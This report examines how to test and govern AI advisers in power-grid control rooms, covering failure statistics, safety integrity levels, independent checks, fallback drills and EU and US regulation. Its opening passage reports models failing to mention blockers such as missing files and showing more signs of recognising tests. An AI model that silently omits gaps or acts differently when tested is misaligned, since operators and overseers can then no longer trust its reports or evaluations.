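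Gaps are harder to spot because the reply may contain no false statement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

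OpenAI says that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests that a control-room supplier could reduce them too, but it would have to test this with its own tool. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading over time, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

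If an AI assistant doesn't mention that data is missing, operators could overlook a problem, as they did before the 2003 blackout when their alarm list stopped updating without warning. Suppose an operator asks an assistant to check 40 substations. The assistant receives data from only 39 and replies that it found no problems. The missing substation may be the one where a storm has cut the communications link.

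The share of replies with an unreported data gap depends on how often data are missing as well as on the model. In an invented example, the assistant fails to mention 20% of the gaps it meets. If data are missing in 5% of requests on ordinary days, 1% of its replies contain an unreported gap. If data are missing in 40% of requests during a storm, 8% of replies do, with the same model. A conventional program can count the substations and print "39 of 40 checked" above the reply, so that the operator does not depend on the model to mention the missing one.

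Tests on actual grid tasks are small. Grid-Mind, the assistant for assessing new connections, failed 7 of its 56 test cases (12.5%). With so few cases, the true failure rate on similar tasks could plausibly be between 6% and 24%. The result also doesn't show how often an assistant would err during an alarm flood or when data are missing.

### Measuring failure in rare events

To learn how often advice fails in emergencies, researchers need to test it on emergencies and report the result separately. If a tool made no mistakes in 29 representative incidents, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 10%. To show that it was below 1%, they would need 299 error-free incidents. A control room with ten serious incidents a year would take about three years to collect 29 incidents and about 30 years to collect 299.

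Replaying old incidents would be faster. The replay should use the data available at the time, with the same gaps and delays, because investigators' later, cleaned-up data would make the test too easy. In a replay of the 2003 blackout, the tool should receive FirstEnergy's failed alarm log and MISO's wrong line status. Unpublished incidents from company records would test language models better than famous ones, because the models may have been trained on the official reports of famous incidents.

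Researchers could also run each incident several times, once with clean data and then with a different fault each time. If the kinds of data condition do not overlap, the overall error rate is

error rate = Σₖ P(condition k in an emergency) × P(wrong advice | condition k)

Suppose that in 60% of emergencies the data are clean, and the tool gives wrong advice in 5% of these cases. In another 30%, important readings are missing, and the advice is wrong in 20% of cases. In the remaining 10%, the network model is outdated, and the advice is wrong in half of cases. The tool's overall error rate in emergencies is then 3% + 6% + 5%, or 14%, almost three times the 5% measured in a test with clean data.

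The first set of percentages has to come from utilities, which would need to record how good their data were during past emergencies. The second set has to come from replays. Accurate reports of a gap have to be counted separately from wrong advice, because a tool that reports it can't assess a substation leaves the operator without help there but doesn't mislead them. Even a large library of replays would cover only kinds of incident that have already happened or that someone has thought to simulate.

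## What testing and safeguards can show before a system is trusted

No set of tests can cover every emergency, so a company that wants to rely on an AI adviser also has to limit how it is used and have safeguards that still work when the advice is wrong. Engineers set out the tests, limits and safeguards in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

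### Grading a use by the harm an error could do

Idaho National Laboratory has developed a method for grading the consequences of AI failures at electric utilities. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) considers AI that is unavailable, wrong or too slow. It rates the consequences from green to red against nine criteria, including outage size and length, injuries, equipment damage, cost and whether staff can still reason about the system. Predictive maintenance gets green, the lowest rating. Software that locates faults gets orange, and AI that controls the grid by itself gets red.

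The researchers also rate the consequences of not using AI as moderate for autonomous grid control and high for fault detection. A utility therefore has more reason to accept the risks of AI for finding faults than for controlling the grid.

*Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) turns the method into a worksheet. Staff score a proposed use from 0 to 5 in nine categories and add up the scores. A total of up to 15 means low risk, 16 to 30 medium and 31 to 45 high.

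Adding up the scores can hide a deadly error. For example, wrong switching advice could kill a repair worker (5 for safety) and destroy a transformer (5 for equipment) at great expense (4 for cost), with no effect in the other six categories. The total would be 14, which counts as low risk. A company should therefore set a minimum risk grade based on the worst single score.

The workbook also sorts common uses into four levels of consequence. The second-highest level covers AI that informs decisions about grid configuration but leaves some time for human review, which would fit a congestion adviser. The highest level is mainly for AI that acts within seconds, but one of its entries includes language models that recommend actions to control-room operators during complex events. Jones and colleagues thus put some advice at the same level as autonomous control, even though a person issues the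 command.

### What the adviser must never recommend

Companies use the workbook to write down what the AI will not do, when it must stop and alert a person, and how much harm a complete failure could cause. Prohibitions work best when ordinary code can test them. For example, a program can test "never return a line to service while a crew's safety lock is on it", provided that somebody has entered the lock, but it cannot test "never endanger a crew". Stewart and colleagues point out that staff verify safety locks by hand because lives depend on them. Using an AI adviser does not remove the need for this check.

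A long list of prohibitions can cause harm too. If the company banned all recommendations to shed load, the adviser could not suggest load shedding even when it may be the only remedy quick enough to prevent a cascading failure. Stewart and colleagues suggest flagging for review a sudden recommendation to shed a large load. A company could keep a short list of forbidden actions, such as changing a relay setting, and a longer list of actions that need a second person's approval.

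### Four stages of testing

The company should set a pass mark for each stage before it sees any results. Otherwise it may choose a mark that the tool has already reached. The marks in this table are examples.

| Stage | What the company does | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | Replays them with the data operators had at the time | No unsafe advice in 30 incidents |
| Simulation | Runs invented incidents, including some with faulty data | No unsafe advice in 3,000 incidents |
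| Shadow operation | Records advice on live data without showing it to operators | Sound advice in 99% of ordinary cases, and a separate review of every serious incident |
| Limited use | Shows operators advice on one type of problem in one region | No unsafe action, and a successful fallback drill every three months |

Stewart and colleagues give 99% as an example of the success rate at which a company might let AI act without approval. An overall rate is a poor basis for that decision because it mostly reflects performance on ordinary days.

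Another weakness of shadow operation is that nobody follows the advice, so reviewers can't observe its effects and have to judge it by simulation or expert opinion. They shouldn't simply count how often it matches the operators' decisions, because a tool that always agreed with them would score perfectly but be useless. Stewart and colleagues suggest running this stage for "some months", but a type of incident that happens once every five years has only about a 10% chance of occurring in any six months.

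The results apply only to the version the company tested. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that a model that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers verified. The same problem arises when a supplier replaces the language model behind an assistant. The company should freeze the version it uses and repeat at least the first two stages after every update.

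### The arithmetic of rare failures

If an adviser fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that an AI adviser's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. This is 3 divided by the failure rate, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If each serious incident counts as one trial and there are ten a year, collecting that many would take 300 years. If the adviser fails once, the requirement rises to about 4,700 trials.

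The trials also have to be independent. If an adviser makes 50 recommendations in one storm, all from the same faulty network model, the recommendations are closer to one trial than to 50.

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of showing that a protective function will work when needed, to a stated probability. Its general standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that is needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities:

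| Level | Average probability of failure when needed | Error-free trials to show it is below the upper limit | Time at ten incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 3 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 years |

The comparison is rough because, for functions needed more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Even SIL 1, the lowest level, requires fewer than one such failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To meet that limit, an adviser facing ten incidents a year would have to fail dangerously in fewer than about 1 in 114 of them.

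Engineers can approve a SIL 3 device without waiting 300 years because they calculate its failure probability from the records of its parts. Suppose a shutdown valve fails on average once in 100 years, and staff test it every year. A failed valve stays broken for six months on average before the next test reveals it, so the chance that it is broken at any moment is about 0.5%, which is within SIL 2. For software, which doesn't wear out, engineers rely on written specifications and strict development procedures.

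Neither method transfers easily to a trained model. The model has no parts with known failure rates, and the Bureau of Indian Standards lists the lack of a prior specification as an obstacle to verification. The report allows for exceptions where scientists understand the relationship between inputs and outputs, because a model can then be transparent and complete enough to meet functional-safety requirements. A model of a transformer's temperature might qualify, but it is hard to see how a language model that interprets alarms could.

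### What simulation adds

A simulator can supply thousands of emergencies quickly. At one minute each, 3,000 take 50 hours. But the resulting bound applies only to the kinds of emergency in the simulator. Let pₛ be the failure rate in simulation, and g the share of real emergencies that the simulator does not represent. In the worst case, the adviser fails in all of those, so the real failure rate p satisfies

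p ≤ (1 − g) × pₛ + g

If pₛ is 0.001 and g is 2%, the bound is about 2.1%, or 1 in 48. Even a million more simulated incidents could not lower the bound below 2%. The adviser might well handle some of the emergencies that the simulation leaves out, but the simulated results are no evidence that it would.

The company can estimate g by checking whether the simulator reproduces real incidents. To show that g is below 2%, the simulator would have to reproduce about 150 incidents without a miss, and one control room would take 15 years to record that many. Simulation is still very useful for finding errors, since a single unsafe recommendation is enough reason to send the tool back to its developers.

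A simulator can also represent the right kind of incident but get the numbers wrong. Stewart and colleagues report that inaccuracies in simulated data can add up to around 10%. Suppose that in the simulation, an adviser's plan leaves line 1 at 95% of its limit after line 2 is lost. If the real loading is 10% higher, line 1 is at 104.5% of its limit. To allow for this, a company could count any simulated loading above 90% as a failure.

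Stewart and colleagues also warn that simulated data are cleaner than real data and often leave out unusual cases the researcher did not consider. If developers train and test an adviser in the same simulator, both steps will miss the same cases. A second simulator, built by other people and using the actual settings of the protection devices, would expose some of these gaps.

### Checks that do not depend on the AI

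Safeguards reduce what a company has to prove about the AI itself. Suppose the AI proposes an unsafe plan in 5% of emergencies, and a separate power-flow check misses 2% of the unsafe plans. An unsafe plan then reaches the operator in 0.1% of emergencies (0.05 × 0.02).

Demonstrating the two rates separately takes far fewer trials. To be 95% confident of both, the company needs about 72 emergencies in which the adviser proposes nothing unsafe, and about 183 unsafe plans, all of which the check catches. Engineers can write the unsafe plans, as long as these resemble the mistakes the adviser makes. Twenty control rooms with ten incidents a year each could collect the 72 emergencies in less than five months.

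A source of error shared by the adviser and the check would undo much of this benefit. If a wrong line status caused errors in both in 1% of emergencies, unsafe plans would reach operators about 11 times as often. The check therefore needs its own network model and, where possible, readings from different meters.

Another kind of check keeps the AI's output within a safe range, whatever happens inside the model. *Taming Silent Failures*, a 2025 proposal aimed mainly at cars, describes a monitor that does this with formal rules. On a grid, such a monitor could reject a redispatch that exceeds a power station's capacity. It could not catch every mistake, because a wrong diagnosis can lead to an action that the rules allow. Advice to do nothing breaks no rule about actions, so the company also has to run contingency analysis on the grid in its current state.

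A company can also limit the AI to actions that engineers have tested in advance. Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, select a small set of useful switching arrangements because searching through all of them in real time is impractical. They aim to lower costs, but a short list is also easier to check. Testing each of 50 arrangements against 800 possible single failures would take 40,000 simulations, or about 11 hours at one second each. However, an unusual emergency may need an arrangement that isn't on the list.

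Stewart and colleagues recommend checking AI recommendations against simple rules or a parallel model, but add that companies can relax these checks as trust grows. Relaxing them would be a mistake if that trust came only from the system's performance in ordinary conditions, because a check that hasn't caught anything for a year may still be the only protection against a bad recommendation in the next storm.

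### Unfamiliar inputs and prediction intervals

An adviser can also abstain, or withhold its advice, for example when an input is unfamiliar. Stewart and colleagues suggest flagging data outside the range seen in training. That would miss the earlier example of a hot day with low demand, because each reading is within range and only the combination is unusual. Catching it requires measuring how far the combined readings are from the training data. Developers can test such a measure by leaving one type of incident out of the training data and checking whether the program flags it as unfamiliar.

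An adviser that abstains when it might be wrong also withholds some good advice. Suppose an adviser would be wrong in 14% of emergencies, and a detector makes it abstain in 30%, including most of those in which it would have been wrong. Operators then get wrong advice in only 3% of emergencies, but they also lose good advice in 19%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well operators manage without advice.

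The other trigger is uncertainty about a forecast. Conformal prediction puts an interval around a forecast and guarantees how often the interval will contain the true value. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the usual procedure, which uses n past cases that played no part in training. For a forecast of line loading, the error in case i is

sᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

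where yᵢ is the true loading and ŷᵢ the forecast. The program sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of misses the company will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. If that error is q, the interval for a new forecast ŷ runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q, and

P(ŷ − q ≤ y ≤ ŷ + q) ≥ 1 − α

For example, with 99 past cases and an α of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4 percentage points and the adviser forecasts that its plan will leave line 1 at 93% of its limit, the interval is 89% to 97% and the plan looks safe. If the forecast is 98%, the interval extends above the limit, to 102%, so the adviser should withhold the plan or mark it as uncertain.

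The guarantee holds because the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that changing their order would not change their joint probability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states this condition and explains that it can fail if a system changes how it acts after calibration, because its future errors may then follow a different pattern. Something similar could happen in a control room, because errors recorded in shadow operation come from a grid that people ran without the advice, and the pattern may change once operators start following the advice.

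*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that the guarantee also holds only on average. If emergencies are rare enough, intervals with 90% coverage could miss the true value in every one of them.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, a 2026 paper, proves a weaker guarantee for conditions that have changed. Coverage is at least 1 − α − ρ if the total variation distance between the old and new conditions is at most ρ. This distance is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. With an α of 10% and a ρ of 30%, the guarantee falls from 90% to 60%. If a severe storm raised ρ to 90% or more, the guarantee would fall to zero. Giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new conditions can help, but only if the company has such cases.

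The shortage of incidents also limits conformal prediction. For 99.9% coverage, the method needs at least 999 past cases, and with fewer the interval has to be infinitely wide. It therefore suits frequent forecasts of load or temperature much better than rare emergencies.

### Protective devices, fallback and logs

Relays, relief valves and automatic shutdown systems should keep working whatever the AI recommends, so they should run on equipment separate from the AI, which should have no way to change their settings. They protect the equipment they control from bad advice, but they don't protect the supply of power.

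The fallback is the non-AI method used when the AI fails or is switched off. Stewart and colleagues want every system to have a manual override and a "watchdog" program that raises an alert when the input data or processing time looks wrong. If the AI has low confidence, control should revert to people or to cautious fixed rules. They compare this with an autopilot returning control to the pilots.

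The comparison also shows that the handover may come at the hardest moment, to people who are out of practice. A company should therefore rehearse the fallback in the middle of a difficult simulated incident, without warning the crew. It could require the crew to assess the state of the grid unaided within ten minutes, well inside the 30 minutes that North American rules allow. Another question in the workbook is who has the authority to disable the AI. The operator on shift should have it, because there may not be time to call a manager.

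Logs let investigators work out what went wrong. Al-Refai and colleagues call for tamper-evident logs, in which any later change leaves a trace, along with records of tool use and of each version of the system's rules. An adviser's log should record the data the adviser received, its advice, the results of the checks and what the operator did. Without the original data, nobody could tell whether bad advice came from the adviser's reasoning or from a wrong reading it was given. Logs in a common format would also let companies pool their incidents, which is the quickest way to get more trials.

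### Testing the crew and the AI together

None of these tests include the person who makes the decisions, so the company should run the simulator trials with planted errors described earlier before limited use begins. Those trials should also include incidents in which the adviser stops working.

The 3/n rule also applies to crews. If each of 29 crews rejects one planted unsafe recommendation, the company can be 95% confident that crews accept fewer than 10% of such recommendations. If one crew accepts it, the company must test 46 crews in total to reach the same conclusion.

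Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates can understate the risk, because a plan that gets past a physics check probably looks reasonable to people too. Suppose the adviser's plan is unsafe in 5% of emergencies and the check misses 2% of the unsafe plans. An unsafe action then follows in 1 in 10,000 emergencies if crews accept 10% of the missed plans, but in 1 in 1,250 if they accept 80%. The planted errors should therefore include mistakes that the automatic checks have missed.

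The tests should sometimes include a neighbouring control room. Stewart and colleagues cite a RAND study that found operators' decisions can become misaligned if some have AI assistance and others don't. Operators in one control room might follow an AI plan to send more power across a border while those on the other side, working without AI, prepare for less.

### A safety case for a congestion adviser

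Suppose a transmission company wants to use a tool like GridOptions to plan switching for the next 24 hours. The safety case in this example is invented and does not describe any TenneT may have for its own tool.

**Claim.** When planners use the adviser for day-ahead congestion on this network, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the plans they carry out leave the grid unable to survive the loss of one component.

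| Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The adviser rarely proposes an unsafe plan | Replays, simulation and a year of shadow operation |
| A separate check catches most unsafe plans | Tests with several hundred deliberately unsafe plans, using a separate network model and a full stability simulation |
| Planners can recognise a bad plan | Trials with planted errors, including some that the check missed |
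| Conditions may change before the switching takes place | A new contingency analysis on live readings before each step |
| The company can manage without the adviser | Unannounced fallback drills |

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions screens its options with fast load-flow calculations, which don't assess stability, so the second argument needs a full simulation. The same paper reports that even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%, which is a reason to want the tool but not evidence that it is safe.

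For the third argument, the company could point out that GridOptions shows planners the evidence for and against each option. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the company would still have to measure how often planners accept a bad plan.

The greatest weakness is that the adviser and the check both rely on the schedule of equipment outages, even though they may use different network models. If a maintenance team forgets to report that a line will be out of service tomorrow, both will assess the wrong network. The new analysis, run on live readings, should reveal the error, provided that the line's status reaches the control room. The company should therefore test this step with deliberately wrong outage records.

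This case would not justify using the same adviser for a sudden overload. Planners have hours to compare options and run a full simulation, while an operator with 15 minutes may have time only for the fast calculation. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, the 2022 demonstration, includes contingency analysis for its suggestions, but notes that operators on a real grid anticipate and deal with most congestion in advance, when the case for an adviser is easier to prove.

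### Where the technical standards stand

No finished international standard sets out how a utility can prove that an AI adviser is safe. *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, first edition, January 2024) is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods without setting requirements. It classifies AI by the type of technology and by how much it influences the safety function. Its methods include supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, and backup components of a different design.

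Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, lists three situations that Part 1 covers: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The second is closest to an AI adviser surrounded by relays and independent checks. Companies will have to use the document together with existing functional-safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, the document applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and it gives specific details on machine learning. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

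AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, takes developers through six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of a safety case. AMLAS suits a model that a company trains for one purpose, such as forecasting line loadings. It is harder to apply to a commercial language model, because the company using it usually can't inspect the training data. AMLAS also concentrates on the machine-learning component, so the company needs separate evidence about its crews.

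People who work on these standards disagree about how soon AI will be ready for safety functions. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, discussed the question in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He expected that anyone who used AI for safety at that time would have to explain why they took the risk, but he could imagine having to explain one day why he had not used it. He wanted AI developers to adopt ordinary safety engineering practices, such as managing requirements and tracking versions.

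### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A company can produce a long safety case without making anything safer. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

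AI could make this problem worse by writing the safety case. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, reports that some suppliers promise to cut certification work by 60% to 80%. He argues that engineers who start from an AI draft spend most of their time checking its contents, which leaves less time to look for hazards it omits. They may also doubt a hazard they found if the AI missed it, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the work. In his model these effects multiply, so three effects that each left engineers with 80% of their ability to find new hazards would together leave them with 51%.

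Siddique's model is theoretical, and some of its numbers are his own estimates. In one study he cites, only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios that four language models generated were valid, though newer models may do better. His remedy, which does not depend on those figures, is for engineers to do their own analysis first and then ask the AI what they missed, or for engineers and the AI to work separately before the results are compared.

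Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod safety case failed because nobody seriously tried to prove it wrong. In a useful case, the company states what result would make it withdraw the tool. For the congestion adviser, that could be a single unsafe plan that passed every check, or a failed fallback drill. An independent reviewer should hold back some of the test incidents so that the developers can't tune the adviser to them. The case should also expire whenever the model or the network changes substantially. These measures answer the complaint about paperwork, but not Siddique's deeper objection that nobody can verify before deployment that the list of hazards is complete.

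About 20 control rooms could produce evidence that might change a sceptic's mind if they agreed on pass marks in advance, froze the software and published every failure. With ten serious incidents a year each, they could collect 300 in 18 months. If the adviser gave no unsafe advice in any of them, it would very probably give unsafe advice in fewer than 1% of such incidents. The sceptic should also want good results from the crew trials, including in incidents where the adviser was wrong or stopped working.

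Even then, 1% is ten times the maximum of 1 in 1,000 that SIL 3 allows. Collecting 3,000 incidents would take the same 20 control rooms 15 years, and they would almost certainly have replaced the software by then. A sceptic could reasonably accept the adviser as one source of advice among several but refuse to let it replace a relay.

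## What laws and regulators require

The testing described so far is almost entirely voluntary. As of December 2026, a power or water company in the EU or the United States can generally put an AI adviser in its control room without first showing a regulator how often the advice is wrong. The company must still follow general rules on operations, cybersecurity and training. The EU has also passed a law that will regulate some of these tools directly from December 2027.

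### The EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. One of these is AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the company that uses it. Four matter most for an adviser:

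- **Data.** The provider has to train and test the system on data that represent the conditions it is meant for and are as complete and free of errors as possible.
- **Accuracy.** The provider has to state how accurate the system is and make it resistant to faults and attacks. The Act sets no minimum, so a provider could state an average that mostly reflects ordinary days.
- **Logging.** The system has to record events automatically, and the provider and the company have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A control room with ten serious incidents a year might therefore hold records of only five.
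- **Human oversight.** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, reject its output and stop it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, explicitly mentions automation bias. Providers must supply the system in a way that lets overseers stay aware that they may rely on it too much, particularly when it gives information or recommendations. But awareness is a weak safeguard, since students in Skitka's study still followed many wrong instructions after explicit training about these errors. A provider could arguably satisfy Article 14 with a training course and an on-screen warning, without measuring how often operators accept bad advice.

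These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before the old deadline, moved the date for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. The lawmakers' main reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the standards, on quality management. Meanwhile, a utility that uses AI must support its staff's AI literacy, though the amended Act doesn't require a particular level.

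Some tools will escape the duties even after 2027. If a supplier sells one unit of an advisory tool before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without complying unless the design changes significantly, so a private company could still buy it in 2030. This gives suppliers a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make the tool safer. Public authorities that use such tools have until August 2030 to comply, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

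Under the Act, the supplier of a grid adviser assesses its own compliance and does not need an outside body's approval before sale. Among the stand-alone uses the Act lists as high-risk, independent assessors currently review only biometric systems. A supplier that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### Is an adviser a safety component?

All of this applies to an adviser only if it counts as a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by a German law firm, notes that the second criterion can cover tools that seem unrelated to safety. The amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or optimisation,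 unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The Commission takes a narrower view in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published two months before the amendment. To count, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The Commission excludes systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented". Its examples for electricity grids are hard to reconcile:

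| What the AI does | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | These are critical functions |
| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | No | It only enriches the operator's decision |
| Warns the control room of an impending outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage |
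| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link to harm, although errors can affect grid stability |
| Predicts consumption and makes recommendations as an assistant | No | It has no direct safety function |

The argument for excluding advisory tools from the high-risk category is that an operator and other safeguards can stop bad advice from causing harm. The Commission also wants companies to consider whether a backup system could prevent the damage. If every tool that informed an operator were high-risk, suppliers of simple load forecasts would face the same duties as suppliers of automatic shutdown systems. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, another law firm's briefing, says the Commission resisted pressure to interpret the category broadly.

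But the reasoning about outage warnings covers only false warnings, which may cause no outage. A missed warning can leave operators thinking the grid is secure, as the failed alarm software did in Ohio in 2003. An advisory system can also recommend the wrong remedy. The explanation for the imbalance forecast is even odder, because the Commission accepts that an error could lead to a malfunction in the electricity supply but finds no direct link to harm.

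Under the Commission's general principles, human involvement has no effect on whether a use is high-risk, so it is hard to exclude an AI adviser just because an operator issues the command. The Act exempts AI that only does preparatory work for a decision, but the Commission says a specific recommendation is too influential to qualify. The Commission also treats AI programs that work together as one system, so a supplier can't avoid the duties by separating alarm grouping from advice. These principles still don't prove that an adviser is a safety component.

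I think an adviser that recommends load shedding in an emergency should count, because its failure could endanger people and the operator may have no time to check it. The case for excluding a planner for tomorrow's switching is stronger. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) can't settle the question, since they acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

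The category also excludes some companies and industries. By the Commission's reading, it covers only companies that a national government has designated as critical, so the same tool can be high-risk at one utility and unregulated at its neighbour. Oil and the nuclear parts of power stations are outside it, and the Act doesn't list chemical plants. An AI adviser at a refinery like Milford Haven, on an oil pipeline like Enbridge's or at a formaldehyde plant would fall under the high-risk rules only by another route, for example as part of a regulated product.

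A utility that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a safety adviser may become the provider, with all the provider's duties. Under the amended Act, the chatbot's original supplier doesn't have to hand over technical documentation if the supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The utility would then have to prove that the system is safe without being able to inspect it.

### What American grid rules cover

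The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. NERC sets binding standards for the country's high-voltage grid under the supervision of a federal energy regulator, and fines can exceed a million dollars a day for each violation. Neither NERC's white paper on AI nor the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is binding. NERC's standards mostly apply to an AI adviser indirectly, through duties that a company has whether or not it uses AI.

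| Subject of the rule | What it means for an adviser | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time assessment | The company must still assess its grid at least every 30 minutes | Whether AI may do part of the work, and how well |
| Quality of monitoring | The company needs criteria for judging its data and the analysis behind its assessments | What error rate is acceptable |
| Cybersecurity | The company must control access, software changes and risks from suppliers | Whether the advice is right |
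| Training | The company must train operators and verify that they can do their tasks | Whether they can reject wrong advice or manage without the tool |

The rule on monitoring, TOP-010, applies one lesson from the 2003 blackout by requiring grid companies to have a monitor that tells operators when the alarm processor has failed. An AI program that groups alarms might stop working while the alarm processor behind it runs normally, so a company could follow the rule and still miss the AI program's failure.

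The American cybersecurity standards apply most fully to computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An AI system that advises on sudden overloads might meet that test, while a day-ahead planner probably wouldn't. American companies must ignore backup equipment when they apply the test, but the European Commission wants companies to take backups into account. An emergency adviser with good safeguards could therefore be covered in the United States and exempt in the EU. Even when the American standards cover an adviser, they require protection from hackers but no check of its recommendations. When a supplier updates the model, the company may have to test whether its security controls still work, but not whether the advice has become worse.

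Rules for other sectors are patchier. Federal rules require pipeline companies to have an alarm management plan and to check that safety-related alarms are accurate. These requirements would matter if an AI filtered the alarms. Water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess risks to their electronic systems, but the sector has no equivalent of NERC's detailed cybersecurity standards.

### A concept note and an audit

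The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to adapt its voluntary framework for managing AI risks into a profile for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan on 7 April 2026. Its examples include plant-monitoring AI that checks for conditions outside those in which engineers have verified it, and diagnostic assistants that give a traceable reason for each recommendation. The profile is also meant to address the need for deterministic behaviour, where the same input always gives the same output. Language models often don't behave this way, so that requirement could restrict them more than any of the binding rules above.

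NIST's concept note is an outline and sets no passing thresholds. NIST was still asking companies how they use AI and which existing policies need reinterpreting. Its *Concept Note* page, last updated the day the note appeared, has an invitation to join a discussion group but no draft of the profile.

New York has gone further in finding out what companies do. On 17 September 2026, the state's utility regulators launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Uses that are spreading include facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). An audit can show which utilities have an AI adviser and what they use it for, but regulators would also need to ask for test results and error records to find out whether the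 advice is good.

### How nuclear and aviation regulators approve systems

Nuclear and aviation regulators have long required companies to show that important systems are safe before using them. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It advises companies to judge an AI system by how much harm its failure could cause and how much autonomy it has, but it creates no new requirements. A study for the US nuclear regulator that autumn looked for gaps in the regulator's rules and guidance, including places where they assume that a person does the work.

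An American nuclear plant needs the regulator's approval before making some changes, such as those that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or make a new kind of accident possible. A plant might conclude that an AI adviser with no connection to the protection system doesn't need approval, and install it based on the plant's own documented evaluation. British plants have to use a safety case to justify changes that could affect safety.

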